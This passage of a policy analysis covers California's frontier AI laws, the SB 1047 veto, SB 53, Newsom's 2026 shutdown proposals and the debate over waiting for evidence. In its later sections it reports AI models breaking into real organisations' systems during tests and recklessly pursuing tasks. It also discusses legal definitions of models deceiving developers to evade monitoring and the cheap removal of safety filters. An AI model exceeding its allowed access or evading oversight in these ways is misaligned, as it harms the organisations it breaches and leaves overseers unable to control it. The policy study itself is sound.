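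Many of the bill's supporters did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that Newsom had earlier warned of the bill's "chilling effect" on smaller players and then faulted it for not covering smaller models. Mowshowitz thought a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He suggested that the real reasons were concern for the industry, lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. He found one commentator who accepted at least part of the veto message as sincere, Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who favoured waiting for better evidence. Even Ball warned that regulating each use of AI separately would be worse.

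Mowshowitz's evidence about Newsom's motive is circumstantial. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills in the month before the veto, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), so he was not against regulating AI in general. But he opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### Wiener's reply

Senator Scott Wiener issued a statement the same day, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He said Newsom was inconsistent in complaining "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and that the governor's office could have raised these points while the text could still be changed. This fairly answers the objections to the bill's design. If the threshold was too crude, an amendment in July could have improved it, and Wiener had shown in August that he would accept amendments.

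Wiener was less convincing about evidence. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis, because leading AI experts had helped to write it. But Newsom had asked for a measurement of how close the danger was, and experts can be right that a danger is serious without having measured that.

Wiener's better argument was about what would happen while the state waited. The companies themselves said the risks were real and growing, yet after the veto no binding American rule restricted them, and their promises were voluntary. Wiener wanted safeguards "while we still have an opportunity to act before a catastrophe occurs". Newsom also thought the state should act before a catastrophe, but the two disagreed about whether it would lose anything by waiting another year or two.

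### If Newsom had signed

The law would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, the usual date for California bills enacted in 2024. Developers seldom publish the figures needed to determine which models it would have covered by 2026, but the bill's text and some arithmetic narrow the possibilities.

Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, is the clearest candidate. It, or any later model of the same size, would have failed the cost test only if 10^18 operations cost less than about 22 cents. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, so its training had probably begun before the law would have applied, and the bill had no transitional rule for models already in training. The duties before release would still have mattered, but a court might have had to decide whether the duties before training applied.

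The effect of the cost test depends on the price of computing. At $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so the two tests coincide. If the price halves, a developer has to use 2 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million, so the effective threshold doubles. As computing gets cheaper, a model that the bill would once have covered can fall outside it without being any less dangerous. The bill also left out small models trained from scratch on a large model's answers, although it covered modified copies of large models.

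Officials could have corrected some of this without the legislature, though not quickly.

| Part of the bill | Starting value | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | More than 10^26 operations | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval, from January 2027 |
| Compute used in fine-tuning | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same |
| Cost of training | More than $100 million, rising with inflation | Legislature |
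| Cost of fine-tuning | More than $10 million, rising with inflation | Legislature |
| Detailed rules for auditors | None at first | Agency, with the board's approval, by January 2027 and yearly after that |
| Critical harms, 72-hour deadline, size of fines | As described above | Legislature, apart from inflation adjustments to the $500 million figure |

Both compute thresholds would have stayed the same throughout 2025 and 2026. The agency would have had to issue new ones by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If it missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have remained in force until it acted.

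Even then, the agency could not have used its power to cover cheap models. Suppose officials had found in 2027 that a model costing $40 million could help an amateur make a pathogen. However far they lowered the compute threshold, the model would still have cost too little to be covered. The committee analysis reassured small companies that only future legislation could change the $100 million figure. Newsom's point about small models is strongest here, because the agency could not have fixed this flaw itself. The EU's law is more flexible in this respect because the European Commission can designate individual models.

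The $100 million figure resembles the 180-day rule for stored email, though it might not have lasted as long. California's legislature passed SB 1047 within a year of its introduction, and public alarm about a cheap, dangerous model would have given legislators a reason to change the figure. But small companies would have had an equally good reason to defend the exemption.

The standard of reasonable care was easier to adapt. A court judging whether a developer had met it could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies that had built similarly powerful models. As good companies improved their testing, the others would have had to keep up, without any agency or legislature rewriting the rules. But courts would have developed the standard case by case, mostly after something had gone wrong.

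It is harder to say whether the law would have made much difference to the incidents of 2026. Its duty to report incidents did not exempt models still in testing, whereas lawyers dispute whether the EU rules cover them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that July, the company would have had three days to tell the attorney general, provided the models were large enough and the break-in demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed the second condition, since breaking into one company is far less serious than causing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The first yearly audits might have found the weakness in OpenAI's containment beforehand, but that is a guess. Lawsuits might also have stalled the law by then, or Congress might have overridden it.

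### The shutdown duty returns

On 18 September 2026, almost two years after the veto, Newsom asked for advice on several measures that resembled ones he had rejected. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. He wanted advice on placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, verifying the companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making companies report incidents in which they lose control of a model. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) links his change of position to the break-ins by AI agents and the public alarm that followed. CBS News noted in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) that the order did not require a kill switch.

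The order helps explain the veto. Its proposal for evaluators covers "large frontier developers", so two years later Newsom was still focusing on the biggest companies, and his worry about small models had not led him to a different approach. His demand for evidence explains the change better. In 2024 he had bet on getting a warning that fell short of a catastrophe, and the incidents provided one. By then, however, a shutdown duty that could have applied from January 2025 was still only a subject for recommendations.

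The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced those recommendations on 18 November. They would let state officials order the immediate emergency shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). In this respect they go further than SB 1047, under which the developer would have written its own conditions for a shutdown and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court to intervene.

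## SB 53: the narrower law California passed a year later

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom asked three experts to advise the state on regulating frontier models: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their working group published its report in June 2025, and the legislature passed Senate Bill 53 less than three months later. The bill mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents to the state. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

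### The working group's report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) presented the group's findings and took no position on any particular bill. It began with the "evidence dilemma", a phrase from an international scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless measures, but if they wait, they may be unprepared for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, but the reason for not waiting is different. Collingridge worried about entrenchment, whereas a sudden jump could do harm before anyone depended on the technology.

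The group did not supply the data-based study of AI's direction that Newsom had called for in his veto message. It found that experts disagreed about how fast capabilities would advance, and that some thought large-scale harm was decades away while others thought it could come within months. It argued instead for a broader idea of evidence that includes simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode.

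The group's main historical lesson about timing came from the internet. Its designers wrote the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other, although researchers were already warning about security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but did not reform the design, and by the time the internet had become a commercial network the flaws were effectively locked in. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". They acknowledged that the early design also made the internet's benefits possible, and that AI differs from the internet because developers can test models in isolation. That difference is less reassuring now that several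 models have escaped from their tests.

The group's other cases resemble that of leaded petrol. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while publicly stressing doubt, and oil companies did the same with their forecasts of global warming. The group did not accuse AI developers of similar motives, but it recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which the state would rely on the companies' expertise and have outsiders check their claims.

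By June 2025, there were more company statements about risk to check than at the time of the veto. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The public knew this because the companies had chosen to disclose it.

The group therefore favoured laws that generate evidence. It recommended public information about safety practices, legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting incidents. It advised starting with a short list of reportable harms to keep reports consistent, and suggested letting the responsible agency extend the list. It also wanted a way to change the compute threshold and, if necessary, to replace compute with another measure. The legislature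 adopted much of this advice but did not give agencies the power to revise the rules.

### How the bill grew and then shrank

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. Three weeks after the working group reported, he added the transparency duties. He credited the group's recommendations in his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

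The July version was considerably stronger than the final law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it would have let the attorney general redefine by regulation, from 2027, which developers the law covered. It would have protected contractors as well as employees who reported dangers. Reportable incidents would have included any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control that damaged someone's money or property. The committee added yearly outside audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

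None of these provisions survived in that form. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. But legislators also tightened the law by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 casualties to more than 50.

The Assembly passed the final text by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The narrower bill won 11 more votes than SB 1047 in the Assembly but one fewer in the Senate.

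### What developers must do

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, across all its stages, took more than 10^26 operations. Heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue was above $500 million in the previous year. A company must count its affiliates' revenue, so it can't avoid these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

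Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

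A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover the company's capability thresholds, its use of outside testers, its protection of model weights and its response to incidents. It must also cover risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the law then requires it to follow the framework. It must review the framework every year and publish any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days.

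All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one. A small company's report can contain little more than the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. A large company must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

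Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential.

Developers of any size have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow:

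- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

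Only deception counts as an incident before anyone has suffered harm.

The new whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. Winshell objects in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that the late amendments excluded too many people. The objection is fair but somewhat overstated, because other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation. They also have more to report now, because SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to ignore its own framework. An engineer outside the safety team has less protection when reporting something dangerous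 but legal, a gap the working group had identified in many older whistleblower laws.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its risks, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. For the smallest company in that class, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish transparency reports and report incidents.

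### What California gave up

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and expensive modified versions | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Before training | Safety protocol, protection against theft, ability to shut the model down | No duty |
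| Safety plan | Publish a redacted protocol; show the attorney general the full one on request | Publish a framework, with redactions, and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed once the company publishes its report |
| Internal use | Assess risks before any use beyond training and evaluation | Send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments |
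| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty; large companies disclose how far outsiders took part in assessments |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; in most cases only after harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report dangers | Employees who manage the risk of critical incidents |
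| Cloud companies | Identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No duty |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| When fines apply | After harm or an imminent threat to public safety | After a breach, even if nobody suffers harm |
| Compute thresholds | Agency revises them every year from 2027 | Department recommends changes; legislature decides |

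The largest difference is who judges whether a model is safe enough. Under SB 53, a large developer could report that its new model carries a serious catastrophic risk and release it the same day, if its own framework allowed this. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release if the risk was unreasonable. Without a reliable test for such risks, that ban might have been hard to enforce. Dropping outside audits is harder to defend, since the working group had argued that the state should verify companies' claims as well as trust them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

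SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few respects. It has no cost test, so a model that passes 10^26 operations stays covered however cheap computing becomes. The state can fine companies for failing to publish a safety plan, even if no harm follows. It also receives regular information about models that companies use internally and never release.

### The first year

The leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, so the existence of published frameworks in 2026 is little evidence of the law's effect. The legislature acknowledged the voluntary publishing in the law's opening findings, but added that not every company's reporting was consistent or sufficient. Under the law, a promise in a framework is now enforceable.

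A dispute over OpenAI shows how this could work. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said the company had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation is unproven, and only the attorney general can take it to court. Before 2026, though, the same complaint would have been about a broken promise that carried no penalty. The case also fits the prediction that outsiders would have to do much of the checking.

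Making promises binding could lead companies to promise less. A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can remove it from its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days. Journalists and rivals would at least see what it had removed.

The law's reporting rules did not cover the best-known incident of the year. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or suffered bodily injury. The July 2025 version of the bill might have covered the break-in, because it counted a loss of control that caused financial or property damage. Wiener said that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake.

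In the two-period example, a low-burden reporting law was worth passing early because it raised the chance of a timely warning. SB 53 can do this only for events that companies must report, and most of those are events in which someone has already been hurt. That is a serious defect in a law meant to produce early evidence. The working group had advised starting with a narrow definition, but it had also suggested letting an agency widen it, which the Office of Emergency Services can't do.

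OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI's lobbying changed, but this does not show that the law had changed how the company tests its models.

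Outsiders can't yet tell how much companies have changed their practices or how many incidents they have reported. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law, so the state may already know things that the public does not. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary of incidents until 2027, and that summary will combine the reports and leave out companies' names.

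### Is a yearly recommendation enough?

SB 53 includes a process for informing later legislation. From 2027 the legislature will receive yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblowers' reports. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three considerations come from the working group's advice on thresholds.

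The department can only recommend changes to the law's definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts let the attorney general change them directly. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which is broadly favourable to the law, doubts whether the department will be able to persuade the legislature. If the legislature does nothing, the old definition stays, whereas under the EU's AI Act a new threshold from the Commission takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

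A recommendation is still better than nothing. California requires a department to examine the definitions on a fixed date, whereas nobody had a duty to tell Congress each year that the 180-day rule for stored email was out of date. If legislators ignore the department's advice, there will be a public record of it. Bommasani and colleagues note that California has also kept an earlier technology law current, amending its data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

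An outdated compute threshold would also do less damage in SB 53 than in some other laws, because the revenue test keeps the heavier duties on large companies even as cheaper computing pushes more models past 10^26 operations. A dangerous model that is cheap to build is a harder problem. The working group warned against defining coverage by a company's size, because small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day need "additional legislation". The July draft would have required the attorney general to alert the legislature promptly if that happened, but the final law does not.

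The yearly review also covers too little. The Department of Technology has no duty to review the reporting deadlines, the size of the fines or the definition of an incident, which was the first part of the law to fail in public.

California began to reconsider that definition anyway, through recommendations that Governor Newsom published in November 2026. In addition to the shutdown power, they call for wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state would set the baseline standards that SB 53 left to companies, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom had recently signed two other laws that could help, SB 813 on independent organisations that assess AI models and AB 1405 on a state register of AI auditors. In 2025, audits had been put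 off until 2030 because there were too few auditors.

These proposals came less than a year after SB 53 took effect, which suggests that California can reconsider an early law quickly. But they came from public alarm and an executive order, before the law's own yearly review had produced anything, and they still need the legislature's approval. Conditions are unusually favourable, since a governor who once vetoed a stricter bill and a company that opposed SB 53 both now want changes. A recommendation from the Department of Technology may be enough now, but is unlikely to be enough when companies are content with an outdated rule and the public isn't paying attention.

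The way officials first apply a law can entrench its weaknesses without any vote. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that shares several contributors with the working group's report, says California's early choices will shape how it manages AI risks for years. Officials have to decide how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports to examine first. If they accept vague frameworks in the first two years, companies will have good reason to treat vagueness as the standard.

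### New York and the pull of an enacted text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before California enacted SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum traces both to SB 1047, which California had rejected. The RAISE Act resembled that bill more closely. As passed, it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. It would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

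New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill with the legislature when signing it. After Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that a central question was whether New York would use this procedure to move closer to California. Governor Kathy Hochul did so in December 2025, when she signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. Illinois later passed its own law. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues say SB 53 inspired the other two.

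SB 1047 had shaped New York's first draft without ever becoming law, so states can copy a bill before anyone enacts it. But an enacted law is more attractive to copy, because companies already have to comply with it. A second state that adopts similar wording adds little to their costs, while one that writes its own rules can expect complaints about a patchwork of state laws. The working group had urged states to harmonise their laws for this reason. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, even though he had said, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, that it "does a little, not enough".

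A state that copies another state's law copies its flaws along with its strengths, and each legislature then has to correct the flaws separately. If California adopts the November recommendations, New York and Illinois could be left with laws modelled on a version that California no longer uses.

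## Waiting for evidence: the argument of 2024 and the events of 2026

Newsom wanted evidence before SB 1047 became law. Dean Ball, who later proposed regulating companies instead of models, had already made a fuller case for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The essay makes specific predictions about how models, companies and governments would behave, which can be compared with what happened in 2026.

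### Three things that must go wrong

Ball wrote in 2024 that he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if evidence of catastrophic risk appeared soon, but he favored waiting for it because legislators could then write a law to fit the real danger. He also thought the evidence would probably prompt the federal government to act, and he considered it better suited than California to regulating frontier models. He disliked the precedent of regulating a new technology on speculation, because he expected several more promising technologies within a decade. He added that AI progress might stall, as it had before.

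The bill's supporters replied that by the time the evidence arrived, it would be too late to act. Ball answered that they had to believe three things at once:

1. Models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those models will escape control.
3. Governments will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found a sudden jump in harm most plausible for cyberattacks. The damage from a cyberattack depends on the value of the target as well as the attacker's skill, so a model that becomes just good enough to breach a valuable target could do great harm at once. He was less worried about biological weapons, because making one takes equipment and many practical steps.

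He considered four ways for a dangerous model to escape control. A developer might publish its weights from the start, but he thought nobody able to spend billions on a model was likely to be so reckless. A company that kept the weights private might control the model badly, but such companies watch how customers use their products, and attempts to get around safeguards leave a visible pattern. Open developers such as Meta and Mistral might copy a closed model that had proved dangerous, but they had investors and the public watching them. Finally, a hostile group or state might build its own model, but few could afford to, and a Californian law would not stop them.

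On indifference, Ball pointed to the pandemic, when the federal government took sweeping control of daily life within weeks. He wrote that when the government feels threatened, "it tends to lash out aggressively". He thought it could even seize a developer's computers under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry.

An argument that needs three premises is weaker than any one of them. The premises here are a sudden leap in capability, poor control of the new model and a failed response. If each had a 50 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, all three would be true one time in eight. But a leap makes the other two more likely, because it leaves the developer with safeguards built for a weaker model and gives governments less time. If the chance of a leap is still 50 per cent, but the chance of poor control after a leap is 70 per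 cent and the chance of a failed response after both is also 70 per cent, all three will be true about one time in four. These numbers are invented, but if the links between the premises double the probability of a catastrophe, that matters a great deal.

Ball also asked his opponents to prove more than their argument required. Models that improve steadily can still improve too fast for a legislature that takes three years to pass a law. A government that cares a great deal about a danger can still act late, without legal authority, or against the wrong target.

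### The case for acting first

In October 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within 18 months. In one year, the share of real programming problems that models could solve on a standard test had risen from 2 to 49 per cent. On the hardest section of a science test, scores had risen from 39 to 77 per cent, close to the 81 per cent that human experts scored. Anthropic conceded that models still gave would-be weapon makers only a little more help than existing software and the internet did, but said this help was growing quickly.

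The government's ability to react fast reassured Ball but partly worried Anthropic, which warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress without preventing harm. Anthropic wanted companies to publish safety policies and test results, with some way of checking them. It preferred a federal law but would accept state laws if Congress was too slow. Anthropic already had such a policy, so a law requiring one would have burdened it less than it would some competitors.

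*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) questions whether waiting produces good evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to study than others. A clean record can mislead too, as the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. The companies that stand to lose from regulation also pay for much of the research, as they did with leaded petrol.

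Casper and his colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it makes process rules more urgent, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures, including registration of models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted one of them, a government AI institute. Casper and his colleagues argue that voluntary record-keeping won't fill the gap, because lawyers warn companies that a written record of a danger may be used against them in court.

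This is a strong reply to Ball because it holds even though legislators knew little. It also means that Ball had a respectable case against SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", but a poor one against its duties to keep records and report incidents.

Casper and colleagues, though, are a little too quick to treat the burden of process rules as negligible. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei describes a problem with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. If a company sets a list of safety requirements for future models in advance, those that hardly matter can take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list.

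Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that companies publish rough safety policies and improve them, as they do with their products, without waiting for a mature science of AI risk, which could take decades. Legislators can't easily copy this, because every amendment means a new political fight, but they can set up expert institutes with limited powers and strengthen them later. Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, was writing about much the same voluntary policies that Anthropic wanted the law to require.

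### How Ball's view developed

Ball supported SB 53 in 2025, after reasoning models such as o1 had impressed him. By then he had also worked in the White House as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In September 2025 he told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that superintelligence was 80 to 90 per cent likely within 20 years.

Ball still opposed ambitious rules, because "regulation invites path dependency". His example was open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They might stop a few AI companies from becoming too powerful, or they might turn out to be terrible. Ball didn't know which, and feared that an early law would settle the question before anyone knew the answer. He was willing to support measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency and protection for whistleblowers. These are process rules, so by late 2025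 he and his critics agreed on a minimum level of regulation.

Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma and explains that Anthropic backed transparency first because nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He wanted outside testing to be mandatory and the government to be able to block dangerous models, similar to how the US regulates aircraft.

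In June 2026, Ball agreed that frontier models needed a federal law, but he objected to the controls the government was then improvising. That month he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said he would keep an independent public voice. Still, he expressed these later views when he was about to work for a company that regulation would affect.

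### Did models leap?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to which the company restricted access in April 2026, is the best candidate for a leap. Amodei writes that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He runs Anthropic, but White House officials also treated the model as a step change.

People who followed the technology had expected a model like Mythos. Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that its models could already help with many of the tasks involved in a cyberattack, and that it expected the next generation to do better. Ball says he had predicted that models with frightening cyber capabilities would arrive in late 2025 or early 2026. Mythos surprised governments mainly because they had not prepared for it. That kind of surprise is less extreme than the leap in Ball's first premise, but it is still dangerous.

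The harm grew more gradually, so governments can still respond to it. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

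Evidence from one field over less than a year is limited. Ball expected biological capabilities to follow soon after cyber ones. Nobody can recall a released virus the way a hospital can repair its software after an attack, and Amodei warns that attackers may have a much stronger advantage over defenders in biology.

### Did dangerous models escape control?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face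 that July, and Meta and Google confirmed intrusions by their own models, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

Ball had considered the risk that companies that keep their weights private would control their models poorly, but he dismissed it mainly because such companies monitor their customers. The models in these incidents were being tested, so monitoring customers would not have helped. In a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, Ball doubted that any large developer would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. He may be right, but a model can do damage before its developer decides whether to release it. By June 2026, Ball himself was warning that companies would increasingly make their most important decisions before any public release, when rules triggered by release don't apply.

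Monitoring customers also has limits. The British agency found attackers using illicitly resold access to models, which makes it harder for a developer to know who its users are. Other attackers used cheap open-weight models.

Ball's essay did not discuss Chinese developers in this context, but they have followed the frontier closely with open-weight models. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 19, 2026* (2026) reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 ranked third on a test of long office projects, behind two Anthropic models, and that Elon Musk had bet that Chinese open-weight models would match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by early 2027. The test does not measure danger, and Musk's bet is weak evidence. If he is right, though, the lag would be about eight months, much shorter than the roughly two years that Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, count between GPT-3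 and a comparable open model, and near the lower end of the 6 to 18 months that Ball thought governments would have.

No government can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. By June 2026, users could shrink GLM-5.2 from 1.51 terabytes to 217 gigabytes to run it on their own machines.

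The intrusions were the kind of warning that a government waiting for evidence hopes for, because they caused alarm without a catastrophe. But the law did little to ensure that anyone outside the companies heard of them. SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in, and the EU's definition of a "serious incident" fits the break-in poorly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. Only the clause on serious harm to property or the environment might plausibly apply. Governments therefore had to rely on the companies to disclose the intrusions voluntarily, as Casper and colleagues had feared.

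### Did governments stay indifferent?

The White House had begun to intervene before June. It vetoed some of Anthropic's plans to give more organisations access to Mythos, although no law gave it specific authority to block a model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that Anthropic could in theory have refused, but would have risked worsening its already poor relationship with the administration. Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

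In May, President Trump withdrew a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China (Just Security). On 2 June he signed a very similar one, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to set up, within two months, a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, and to create a voluntary framework for early government access to models. Developers would give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, compared with 90 days in the draft. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

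Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers (CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*). Ball says the government gave about 90 minutes' notice.

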